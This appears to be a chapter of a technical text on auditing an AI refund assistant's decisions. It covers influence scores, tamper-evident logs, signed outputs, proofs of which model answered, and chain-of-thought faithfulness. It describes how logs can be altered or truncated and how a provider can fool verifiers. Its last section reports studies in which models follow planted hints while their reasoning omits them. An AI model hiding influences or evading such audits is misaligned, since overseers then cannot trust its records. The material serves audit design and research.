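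A model with one weight can illustrate the approximation's accuracy. The training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - z)^2$, so the best weight is the average, 5. Here $H = 1$ and the gradient for 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the estimated change from removing 9 is −4/3, which gives a weight of 3.67. The correct weight is 3, the average of 2 and 4. The formula divides the gradient by $n$, while the exact change divides it by $n - 1$, so the error is large with three numbers but negligible with a million.

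Influence scores are harder to compute accurately for large neural networks. Training usually stops before it reaches an exact minimum, and $H$ is too large to compute in full, so researchers also approximate $H$. The scores are therefore a guide to which documents to examine more closely.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open OLMo models, searches the training data for long word-for-word matches with a model's output and displays the documents that contain them. The search takes seconds, and the results help users check facts or spot copied text.

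But a match does not show that the matched document affected the output. Suppose the assistant writes "items may be returned within 30 days of purchase", and OLMoTrace finds that sentence on a retailer's website. Thousands of other pages may contain the same sentence, and if so, deleting this one from the training data would not change the output. The model may also have copied the sentence from the policy in its context. A page that explained the same rule in other words could have affected the model more without producing a match. Wang and colleagues call a link in an agent's run a "candidate" when content could have flowed from a source to a claim but nobody has established that the source supports the claim. A match in the training data deserves similar caution.

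Influence functions can miss a cause too. If the training data contain fifty copies of a page, removing any single copy may make almost no difference, so each gets a low score even if the model learned the sentence from them. The researcher has to estimate the effect of removing all fifty together.

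## Protecting records against alteration and omission

Rerunning the refund assistant without the memo is useful only if the log still holds all the inputs the assistant received on 7 April. If someone has deleted the memo's entry, the auditor can't run this test and has no reason to suspect that an entry is missing.

The shop operates the log and has the clearest motive to change it. An intruder might want to erase their tracks. The agent may also be able to edit the log, because a coding agent that runs shell commands under its harness's user account can change the harness's files. Access controls can stop the agent and many intruders, but not the shop, which sets them. The alternative is a tamper-evident log, which lets anyone who checks it detect later changes.

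### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always give the same hash, but adding a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash is very strong evidence that the data are the same.

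A digital signature shows who vouched for some data. The signer computes it from the data and a secret private key, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. The check fails if the data have changed or if the signature was made with a different private key.

### A hash chain over four events

In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

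$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{record}_i)$$

$H$ is the hash function, ‖ means joining two strings end to end, and $h_0$ is a string of zeros. The table applies the formula to four events from the refund run, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Record | Original hash | Hash if someone deletes the memo entry and recomputes the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Search returns the order record | 7c1e | 7c1e |
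| 2. Search returns the staff memo | b250 | (deleted) |
| 3. Date tool returns 34 | 19fa | 4d08 |
| 4. Assistant approves the refund | e6d3 | c377 |

Suppose someone deletes record 2 and changes nothing else. An auditor checks the chain by recomputing each hash. Record 3 now follows record 1, so the auditor hashes record 3 together with record 1's hash, 7c1e, and gets 4d08. The log lists record 3's hash as 19fa, so the check fails. If 19fa is replaced with 4d08, the check fails at record 4 instead, because record 4's hash was computed from 19fa.

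But anyone who can write to the whole log can also replace e6d3 with c377. The rebuilt chain passes every check, because computing hashes requires no secret. The documentation of *halo-record*, Brian Kuan's open-source package for keeping such chains, gives the example of an operator who deletes a bad day's records and reseals the chain. Deleting records from the end is even easier, because the first three records still verify unchanged if record 4 is removed.

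If each record is signed, an intruder without the private key can't rebuild the chain but can still remove records from the end. The shop has the key, so it can rebuild the chain and sign the new version.

### Leaving a hash with someone else

The shop can't change a hash it has already given to an outside party. If that party received "4 records, e6d3" on 7 April, a log that now has three records and ends in c377 is clearly not the same log. A timestamping service can provide this evidence by signing the hash together with the date, and a witness can do so by storing the latest hash at regular intervals. Neither needs to read the records, and *halo-record* sends its witness only the number of records and the last hash. The witness has to be independent, because one that the vendor runs proves nothing to a customer (Zorz 2026, *Halo-record*).

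This protection starts only when the witness collects the hash. The refund run ended at 10:15:07. If the witness collects a hash every hour on the hour, the shop has until 11:00, about 45 minutes, to remove the memo and rebuild the chain.

A witness that holds only a hash of the records can show that some are missing but can't restore them. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and took roughly 17,600 actions in five days. Kuan told Zorz that the company said only some of the agent's logs were recoverable. In such cases, investigators need a second copy of the records on a machine the intruder can't reach.

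### Merkle trees

A hash chain is awkward for a customer who wants to check only their own refund. To connect one record to the latest hash, they need all the later records, including those about other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root:

```
               root
             /      \
          ab          cd
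         /  \        /  \
        a    b      c    d
        |    |      |    |
     order  memo  date  approval
     record       tool
```

Here `a` is the hash of the first record, `ab` is the hash of `a` and `b` joined, and the root is the hash of `ab` and `cd` joined. To prove that the memo entry is in the log, the shop gives the auditor that entry, `a` and `cd`. The auditor hashes the entry to get `b`, hashes `a` and `b` joined to get `ab`, and then hashes `ab` and `cd` joined. If the result equals the root that a witness holds, the entry is in the log. The pair `a` and `cd` is called an inclusion proof.

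Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, the proof for a log of a million records needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the assistant's next run adds three records to the existing four. The new root is the hash of the old root joined to one hash that covers the three additions. Anyone who kept the old root can use that one hash to confirm that the first four records are unchanged. Other sizes can take more hashes, but *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives a maximum of $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ for a log of $n$ records, which is 21 for a million records. If the shop had deleted the memo's entry in the meantime, it couldn't produce a valid proof.

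### Certificate Transparency

The web already relies on logs of this kind. A browser accepts a website as genuine because an organisation called a certification authority has signed a certificate linking the site's name to its public key. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong party, that party can impersonate the site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public, append-only logs built as Merkle trees, so website owners can look for ones they never requested.

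According to DigiCert, a certification authority, Google first required logging in 2015 and extended the requirement to ordinary website certificates in April 2018. Google's policy for its Chrome browser then gave authorities until 15 June 2026 to log all the website certificates they issue. The system is still changing. Version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency is an experimental specification, and Let's Encrypt, another authority, planned to shut down its logs that use the original interface in February 2026 in favour of a newer design (Aas 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*).

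Logging makes a bad certificate detectable, but someone has to check the logs. From February 2024 to August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare writes that it learned of them through reports to its vulnerability programme and the Certificate Transparency mailing list, and that it found no evidence that attackers had exploited the error. According to the security news site Red Hot Cyber, Cloudflare acknowledged that it had not set up regular checks of the logs and had found the problem too late.

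Fewer people are likely to read an agent's log than a certificate log. The customer who asked for a refund doesn't know that staff memos exist, and the shop can't publish a log full of customers' messages. Some browsers also reject unlogged certificates, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log every certificate they issue. A payment service could similarly refuse to pay a refund unless the shop proved it had logged the approval. That would force the shop to log the approval, but not the search that returned the memo.

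### Showing different logs to different auditors

The shop could also keep two trees, one with the memo to show a regulator and one without it to show the customer. Each tree would produce valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log's operator can get around their auditing mechanisms this way, so users have to trust the operator. *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft design for logs of messaging users' public keys, describes the resulting split as permanent and easy to detect. It is permanent because no consistency proof can connect two trees with different histories. But to detect it, the regulator and the customer have to compare roots, and they may never be in contact.

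Witnesses can compare a log's roots on behalf of auditors. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness signs a new root only after checking a consistency proof from the last root it signed. One honest witness is enough to show that the log it sees only grows, but it takes several to show that everyone sees the same log. The project reports 15 witness devices, held by different custodians. If auditors accept a root only with signatures from 8 of the 15, two conflicting roots need 16 signatures, so at least one witness has to cheat by signing both. If auditors require 11 signatures, at least seven have to cheat. However, a single team is responsible for all 15 devices, and Transparency.dev wants more independent organisations to run witnesses.

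The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda says that newer transparency logs protect better against split views. Their users also check the inclusion proof, whereas browsers check only a signed timestamp that commits the log to including the certificate.

### False and missing records

All these checks concern what happens after a record enters the log. If the harness writes a false record, the chain still verifies, as it did in Dai and colleagues' tests with aider. Witnesses wouldn't have helped, because they don't check whether records are true.

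A chain also has no gap where the harness never wrote a record. If the harness skips the memo's entry, the date tool's record becomes number 2 and every hash matches. A witness can't detect this omission either, because its count includes only records that the harness wrote. The count can expose the removal of records that existed when the witness last received a hash. The documentation of *halo-record* says that a chain alone can't prove completeness and that a witness can, but the claim about the witness goes too far.

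An auditor needs a record from another source to detect such an omission. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agent and each outside service keep their own records, linked by a shared trace ID. Each service would record the request it received, not the agent's account of it. In the refund run, the database of customer files would record that it returned the memo at 10:15:02. If the assistant's log left out the memo, an auditor could find the omission by comparing the two records.

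But the shop runs both the assistant and the database, so it could remove the memo from both. The payment service is independent but never received the memo. Kuehlewind and Birkholz state that their design does not solve the problem of all the parties colluding, or of a service refusing to record what happened.

### Designs for agent logs

Few systems for tracing agents appear to use any of these protections. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a June 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, distinguishes traces that are only logged from those that are tamper-evident or attested, meaning backed by a signed statement about the machine or software that produced them. They found no mention of tamper-evidence, signing or attestation in the published descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they reviewed. Some of those systems may have protections that the descriptions leave out, and the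 survey covers only a curated set of 71 works. An auditor who relies on a trace without these protections has to trust whoever holds it.

The proposals to change this are at an early stage. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design and *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) are both Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet. Individuals proposed them, and neither is an adopted standard. Internet-Drafts expire after at most six months unless someone updates them, and these versions were due to expire on 19 November and 29 September 2026, respectively. Other drafts, such as *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (G, 2026), compete with them.

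Sharif's format requires eleven fields in every record, including the time, the agent's version, the type of action and the hash of the previous record. Records are written in JSON, a text format that allows the same data to appear with different spacing or field order. These differences would change the hash, so the software converts each record to a standard form before hashing it. Signatures are optional. A session should end with a closing record that gives the number of records and a single hash for the whole session, which the operator should store in a separate system. If someone cuts off the end of the log, the closing record is missing.

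To protect privacy, Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and stores their hashes instead. An auditor who had only these records couldn't read the memo. If the shop kept the text elsewhere, the hash could confirm that nobody had changed it, but it couldn't recover deleted text. Hashes also hide short values poorly. If the date tool returns a bare number, anyone can hash every number from 0 to 90 and see which one matches.

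The format also lets operators erase personal data, which a hash chain would otherwise prevent. The operator replaces the record with a "tombstone" that gives the reason for deletion and keeps the original record's hash, and checking software accepts the break. The shop could use a tombstone to remove the memo's entry and cite a privacy law. The auditor would see that a record was gone but couldn't tell from the chain whether the stated reason was true. The chain also doesn't protect the tombstone's text, because the next record's hash covers the deleted record instead.

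The drafts describe an architecture that involves many parties, while *halo-record* is software that a developer can install now and attach to an agent with one line of Python. It too stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw arguments. In August 2026 Kuan told Zorz that most adopters were engineers and security researchers trying it out. Kuan hopes to fund the project by running a witness service.

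### Signatures attached to the output

Some systems attach signed evidence to the output itself, so that it doesn't depend on the operator's log. The best-known example is the content credentials standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021. The camera, editing program or AI generator adds a record of what it did to the image, video or other media file, and signs that record together with a hash of the content. A later change to either makes the check fail. Suppose the refund customer sends a photograph of a leak, and its credentials show that an AI image generator made it. The shop would have good reason to doubt the fault. But a screenshot of the picture would have no credentials, and websites can strip them when they compress a picture. Many genuine photographs have none either, so the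 shop can infer almost nothing from their absence. An invisible watermark can sometimes be used to find a stored copy of the history, but only if the creator added the watermark and someone kept the copy.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signatures for responses from language models. The model provider hashes the request it received and the response it returned, then signs the two hashes together. The client recomputes both hashes and checks the signature. When the response arrives in pieces, a hash chain that starts from the request's hash covers them, so the client can detect a missing, added or reordered piece. The client can also require a signature, and a provider that can't supply one should then return an error, so a missing signature is a warning sign in this case, unlike missing credentials on a photograph.

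In the refund case, this would create evidence the shop couldn't alter. The provider is outside the shop and received the memo as part of the model's input. If the shop later deleted the memo from its stored copy of the request, the copy would no longer match the provider's signature. AEX lets the client choose which fields of the request the signature covers, so this works only if the messages are included. The signing key also has to belong to the provider. Guan allows a gateway to sign instead, and if the shop ran that gateway, it could sign an altered version. Even with the provider's signature, the shop could withhold the whole exchange.

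Guan tested a prototype on one machine, with a simulator in place of a model. In five scenarios, each run 20 times, the median time to check a response ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. This suggests that the cryptography adds little delay, but no real provider took part in the test.

Guan notes that a response with a valid signature may still be false, and that the provider may have added hidden instructions or documents to the input. An intermediary may have rewritten the request or response badly, even if it signed a statement that it made the change. The signature also doesn't prove which model weights the provider used, so a provider could run a cheaper model than the one the shop paid for and still produce a valid signature.

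## Verifying which model produced the output

The refund's trace lists model-a-0312 as the model that responded, but an auditor has to trust the provider that the name is correct, even if the provider signs its responses.

A provider can save money without changing the model's name. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways to do this: using a smaller or older model, skipping layers, shortening the context, lowering the reasoning budget, or returning a cached answer to a similar request. Another is quantization, storing each weight in fewer bits. A 4-bit weight needs a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit weight, but it can take only 16 values instead of 65,536. The quantized model usually writes equally fluent text, so a customer is unlikely to notice the change, but the model may decide borderline cases differently.

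Some deviations are accidental. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It stopped the software from picking the most likely tokens, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. They also cite tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2. Some companies' tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version. In the Anthropic case, a log with the correct model name would still have misled an auditor, so a useful check has to cover the software and settings as well as the weights.

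Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that safety evaluators also can't confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get.

An outsider can run the model again, rely on a chip's signed statement about the software it ran, or ask for a mathematical proof.

### Running the model again

A verifier who has the weights can run the same input through a trusted copy of the model. Rounding may make the outputs differ slightly even if the provider is honest. Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, therefore scores how far each of the provider's tokens is from the one the trusted copy would have picked.

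The verifier doesn't have to generate the reply again. It feeds the prompt and the finished reply through the model together and gets the scores for every position at once. Servers often process existing text three to five times as fast as they generate new text, so a check costs less than the original run. The verifier then uses the provider's seed to recreate the random number $g_i$ that the sampling software added for each token. If $u_i$ is a token's score, $\tau$ the temperature and $c$ the token the provider claims, the gap is

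$$\delta = \max_i\,(u_i + \tau g_i) - (u_c + \tau g_c).$$

Suppose the verifier is checking the token after "because the item is", and three tokens have these scores once the noise is included:

| Token | Score with noise | Gap if the provider claims this token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| faulty | 5.4 | 0 |
| defective | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| old | 2.1 | 3.3 |

A gap of 0.1 could come from rounding, but a gap of 3.3 almost certainly couldn't, so "old" would suggest a different model, seed or setting.

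Without the seed, the same token would be much weaker evidence. A model that gives "old" a probability of 2% will pick it once in 50 times, and the verifier couldn't tell whether this was one of those times. With a shared seed, over 98% of an honest provider's tokens match. But a provider that can choose the seed after seeing the scores can search for one that makes a particular token win.

One token is rarely enough for a verdict, so the verifier caps very large gaps and then averages the gaps over many tokens. Suppose that, over 300 tokens, an honest provider has 6 gaps of 0.1 and a provider with a compressed model has 30 gaps of 0.5. The averages are 0.002 and 0.05. To set the threshold, the verifier first measures the averages that honest runs produce on the kinds of hardware it accepts.

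In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, 300 tokens were enough to separate 4-bit models from the originals almost perfectly. A randomly chosen compressed sample scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one more than 99.9% of the time. With Llama 3.1 8B, smaller changes, such as raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, took up to a few thousand tokens to detect. With a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, the temperature change was hard to detect when the verifier accepted two types of chip, because the scores of honest samples then varied more.

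These sample sizes suit an auditor who wants to know whether a provider routinely compresses its model, since routine compression affects every reply and will show up in a random sample. They are less helpful in the refund dispute. The assistant's message may have only a few dozen tokens, and a provider that switches to a cheaper model only at busy times might have done so on 7 April but not while the auditor was checking.

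Re-execution requires no extra computation from the provider, but the verifier needs the weights, the complete input and the seed. Song objects that a customer of a closed model has none of these, since the input may include the provider's hidden instructions. The shop would need an auditor with access to the provider's internal systems. For open models, anyone with suitable hardware can do the check today by sending requests at temperature 0, which needs no seed. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B.

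Other researchers instead collect many replies from the provider and test whether they follow the same distribution as replies from a trusted copy of the model. One such test, by Gao and colleagues, needs only the text of the replies, not scores or seeds. But many different texts are plausible replies to the same prompt, so a dishonest provider has far more freedom than it would with a fixed seed.

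### Fingerprints of activations

A provider can send a compressed record of the model's activations with each reply instead of sharing a seed. *TOPLOC*, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues published in 2025, uses the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and their positions. The verifier runs the reply through its own copy of the model and checks whether the same positions have nearly the same values. A compact encoding reduces the record to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full set of values from Llama 3.1 8B.

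In its own tests, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or number format without a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues dispute that it can detect small deviations such as quantization, because it uses one threshold for all models. Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, uses random projections of the activations. It detected 4-bit quantization from two output tokens, so the refund message alone would be long enough to check.

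However, any activation fingerprint has a more basic weakness, which is that it shows the stated model could process a text and produce those activations, but not that it generated the text. Suppose an employee of the provider types "We refuse the refund", runs the stated model over those words and sends the resulting fingerprint. The verifier runs the same model over the same words, gets the same activations and accepts the fingerprint. The provider could also generate the reply with a cheaper model and then run the stated model over it once, which is faster than generating it with the stated model. Token-DiFR would detect both tricks in a long enough reply, because the trusted copy would often have picked different tokens.

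### Signed statements from hardware

Some processors can run a program in protected memory that the machine's owner can't read or change. This is called a trusted execution environment, and some recent AI chips have one. When the program starts, the processor hashes its code. On request, it produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that contains the hash together with a small piece of data the program chooses. Each processor has its own signing key, and its manufacturer has signed the matching public key, so a customer can trace the signatures back to the manufacturer.

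An attestation made when the server starts contains nothing about the refund. To connect the two, the serving program can create a new pair of keys in protected memory and include the public one in the attestation. It then hashes the weights as it loads them, and signs a statement for each reply:

```
Attestation, signed by the processor
    hash of the serving program     a41c
    public key of the program       K

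Statement for the refund, signed with the private key for K
    hash of the weights             77e0
    hash of the input               0b9d
    hash of the output              c256
```

The manufacturer certifies the processor's key, the processor attests to the program and K, and K's signature ties the three hashes together. The signature must cover all three, because if the program signed only the hash of the weights, the provider could run the claimed model on one machine for show and send customers' requests to another.

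The hash a41c identifies the serving program but doesn't show an auditor what the program does. Someone has to read the source code, confirm that it hashes the same weights it uses, and check that it compiles to a program with this hash. Providers often keep their serving software private, so the shop may have to rely on a reviewer to whom the provider has given access.

This approach suits live services because the model runs only once, in its usual number format, with some extra work to encrypt data. But it requires trusting the manufacturer. Song lists the manufacturer's root keys, the chip's firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through things like timing and power use. The method works only on chips with the right features, and Song notes that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over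 inference*, the declared threat model of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, leaves out sophisticated physical attacks.

How much the physical gap matters depends on who might attack. Anthropic and Pattern Labs have described a system called Confidential Inference, designed in part to protect users' data and prevent theft of Anthropic's weights. In this system, only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read encrypted data. A provider that wants to protect its own weights has good reason to guard the machines. But when a customer wants to check whether the provider substituted a different model, the suspect is the provider, which may keep the machines in its own building.

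### Commitments, proofs and zero knowledge

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an output without the verifier trusting a chip or having the weights. The provider first commits to the weights by publishing a short fingerprint of them, such as a Merkle root, and can't later find other weights that match it. Anyone can recompute an open model's root from its public weights. For a closed model, the commitment shows only that the weights have stayed the same, so an evaluator's results apply to the customer's model only if both received proofs against the same commitment.

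The proof itself relies on the fact that checking a calculation can be much cheaper than doing it. Most of a forward pass is matrix multiplication. Suppose the provider claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The verifier picks a random vector, say (1, 10), and multiplies both sides by it. On the left, the second matrix turns the vector into (65, 87), and the first turns that into (239, 543). On the right, the claimed product also gives (239, 543). If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50, the right side would have been (239, 553), and the check would have failed.

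Multiplying two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while this check takes 75 million. A false claim passes only if the random numbers cancel the error, which is very unlikely when they come from a large range. The provider must fix its answer before it knows the random vector. In practice, it first commits to all its intermediate numbers, and a hash of those commitments determines the random choices, so the verifier doesn't have to take part.

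The verifier still needs the matrices for this simple check. Systems for language models use a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a very large sum to a claim about one value. The provider then opens its commitment to that value. For steps that are not just sums and products, such as the softmax, the provider shows that each result comes from a fixed table.

A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals only that the statement is true. Without this property, each proof reveals a few values calculated from the weights. Solberg (2026) estimates in *Sable* that about 19,000 proofs from that system would reveal the weights completely. This is harmless if the model is open, but a company with a secret model could not hand out such proofs.

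The proof also needs a calculation with exactly one correct result, which rules out ordinary floating-point inference because its rounding can vary. Most proof systems therefore prove a version of the model that uses only integers and has a fixed rule for every rounding step. The provider also has to serve customers with this version. If it answers with the floating-point model and proves the integer one, the two may give different answers about the refund.

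### The falling cost of a proof

*zkLLM*, by Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), proved inference for models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Karvonen and colleagues report that the commitment for the largest model took 986 seconds and the proof took 803. *TOPLOC* multiplied both times by 2,000 to estimate the time needed for a 2,000-token reply, and got 23 days for the commitment and 18 for the proof. Karvonen and colleagues repeat these figures to argue that proofs are impractical.

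The estimates are almost certainly far too high, because a provider needs to commit to its weights only once and can prove a finished reply in one pass instead of starting again for every token. Solberg reports that Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per parameter and token. That comparison works only if zkLLM's 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens, in which case proving all of them took minutes.

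Two systems from 2026 handle larger models. One is Sable, which Solberg of MoonMath.ai built and tested on Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. Proving a 4,096-token sequence on one GPU took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests uses ranging from consumer products to checks on whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this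 model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second, so it needs about 9 seconds for the same number, making it over 5,000 times faster.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest text tested | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Speed on one chip | About 44 tokens a second | About 110 tokens a second |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | About 72 to 94 times |
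| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |
| What a proof covers | Every generated token, the random draws and the stopping rule | By default, one token |
| Same top token as the 16-bit model | 86% of positions | 91% to 93% of positions |

The teams used different chips, models and baselines, so the rows on speed and overhead don't show which system is more efficient. FlashProve's speed is an average over batches of 24 requests. A full batch takes more than three and a half minutes, so a customer would get the proof well after the reply.

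According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof at default settings shows that a particular token has the highest score after a given stretch of text. This is narrower than Constantin's description, in which each proof shows that the committed weights produced the reply. In the refund case, the proof might establish that "faulty" is the model's top choice after "because the item is", but not that the model produced the earlier words. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser test than whether each was the top choice. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, and the refund assistant ran at temperature 0.7, where sampling often selects a token other than the top choice. A reply that the provider cut short would also pass as a complete shorter one.

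Sable covers more of what an auditor would want to know, but the integer model it proves is less accurate than the original. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. The effect on practical tasks was smaller. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored at most 1.6 percentage points lower on a broad multiple-choice test and 1.7 points lower on maths word problems. Most users could tolerate that loss, but it would affect every reply the provider wanted to be able to prove.

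A proof is also only as reliable as the software that checks it. The FlashProve team used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, meaning that a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing. Pogorelec reports that the system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and that Anthropic does not promise the three agree. People still have to compare them by hand.

### Proving a random sample of the computation

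Song, an independent researcher with no connection to Anthropic's project, designed FlashProve-Next to avoid the integer model. The provider serves customers with its normal floating-point software, which saves certain intermediate results. Afterwards, a separate program commits to these results and proves only a random sample of the computation. For each sampled block, it recomputes the output from the saved inputs and checks that the saved output is within the range that rounding allows. Errors don't accumulate from block to block, because each check starts from the numbers the model actually used. The commitment can also cover the provider's hidden instructions without revealing them.

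If a fraction $\sigma$ of the blocks is wrong and the prover has to check $k$ random blocks, at least one wrong block is in the sample with probability

$$1-(1-\sigma)^k.$$

If half the blocks are wrong, the chance that none of 105 samples hits a wrong block is $2^{-105}$. The chance must be this small because a provider can retry in private, changing an irrelevant value each time, until the random choices avoid the wrong blocks. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts, which leaves a chance of $2^{-41}$, or about one in two trillion.

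The guarantee applies only if the share of wrong computation reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold needs more samples, which Song divides into three groups:

| Threshold | Samples per group | Total | Proving cost compared with the default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (default) | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

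Song writes that, under the default, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every reply and still be accepted. This seems too pessimistic. If every sampled block must pass, as the formula implies, a provider with 49% of its blocks wrong would almost never pass, while one with 1% wrong would pass a group of 105 samples about 35% of the time. But an auditor should rely only on what the system guarantees, and the default makes no guarantee about providers with less than half of their blocks wrong.

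Song chose this threshold to catch providers cutting costs. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every block wrong, and mixing two models token by token would save little, since both would have to stay in memory. In the refund dispute, however, a single token might turn an approval into a refusal, and Song explicitly excludes small changes made to the output after the provider has done the full computation.

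The prototype has mostly run on small models. A proof for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. That run used a faster setting, which allows far fewer attempts and a failure chance of up to about one in a million. Song has not yet finished the argument that this faster version is zero-knowledge. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also replace full proofs with sampled checks, so the idea isn't limited to this design.

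### A verified refund

If the provider could prove both model calls in the refund run completely, including the weights, input, temperature, seed and every output token, the auditor would know that the provider had not substituted a cheaper model and that the staff memo was in the input. Such proofs would also strengthen the test in which the shop reruns the assistant with and without the memo. If every run were proved against the same commitment, a difference in approval rates could not be due to the provider switching models between runs.

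A proof of the original run, a hardware attestation or a successful re-execution would be equally valid whether or not the memo had changed the decision. To build a proof like Sable's, the provider has to commit to the numbers the model computed in reaching the approval. Those numbers include any effect the memo had, but the proof confirms only that the arithmetic is right.

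## Chain-of-thought as a record of reasoning

Before the refund assistant replied to the customer, its model may have written out some reasoning. Suppose the log of 7 April contains this chain-of-thought:

> The customer bought the item on 4 March, 34 days ago, which is over the 30-day limit. But they report a fault, and faulty items have a 90-day limit, so I approve the request.

A manager can read this reasoning text in seconds, unlike the activations behind it. The text doesn't mention the staff memo, so the manager might conclude that the memo had no effect. That conclusion is safe only if the text reliably includes whatever influenced the model's decision.

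### Written and unwritten computation

A chain of thought is part of the model's computation, because later forward passes take it as input. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) describes chain-of-thought as this kind of feedback. Once a model has written a figure such as "34 days", it can use that figure in later steps.

A model can't do some tasks without such notes. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass therefore can't in general carry out a search whose length depends on what it finds along the way. Suppose order 7731 replaced order 6120, which replaced order 5408, and so on. To find the original order, the model has to read each record before it knows which one to read next, so a single pass can't follow a long enough chain. If the model writes down each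 number, the next pass can continue from there.

But each pass also performs a huge number of operations on the whole context, including the memo, and adds only one token to the text. Boman notes that later passes may not use that text. Deciding on the refund doesn't require a long search, so the model could have computed the decision to approve it before generating any text.

Researchers describe this with three letters. P is the prompt, meaning everything in the model's input, C is the chain-of-thought, and A is the answer. P can influence A along two paths:

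```
P ───► C ───► A     through the written reasoning
P ──────────► A     directly
```

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) calls reasoning faithful when the information that determines the answer goes through the chain of thought. The memo could have affected the approval directly. It could also have affected the approval through the chain of thought without being mentioned there, for example by making the assistant write "the customer reports a fault" instead of "nobody has confirmed the fault".

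### Planted hints

Researchers measure how often reasoning leaves out an influence by adding a known one to the prompt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models questions with cues that pointed towards a particular answer, such as worked examples in which the correct option was always the same letter. The models often followed the cue and wrote plausible reasoning that didn't mention it.

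Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, on models trained to reason at length before answering. As *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises it, they added six kinds of hint to questions from two exam-style test sets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning disclosed the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* repeated the test on three open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The hint was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, metadata that contained the answer, or black squares that marked it. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time, and almost always when the hint was metadata or black squares.

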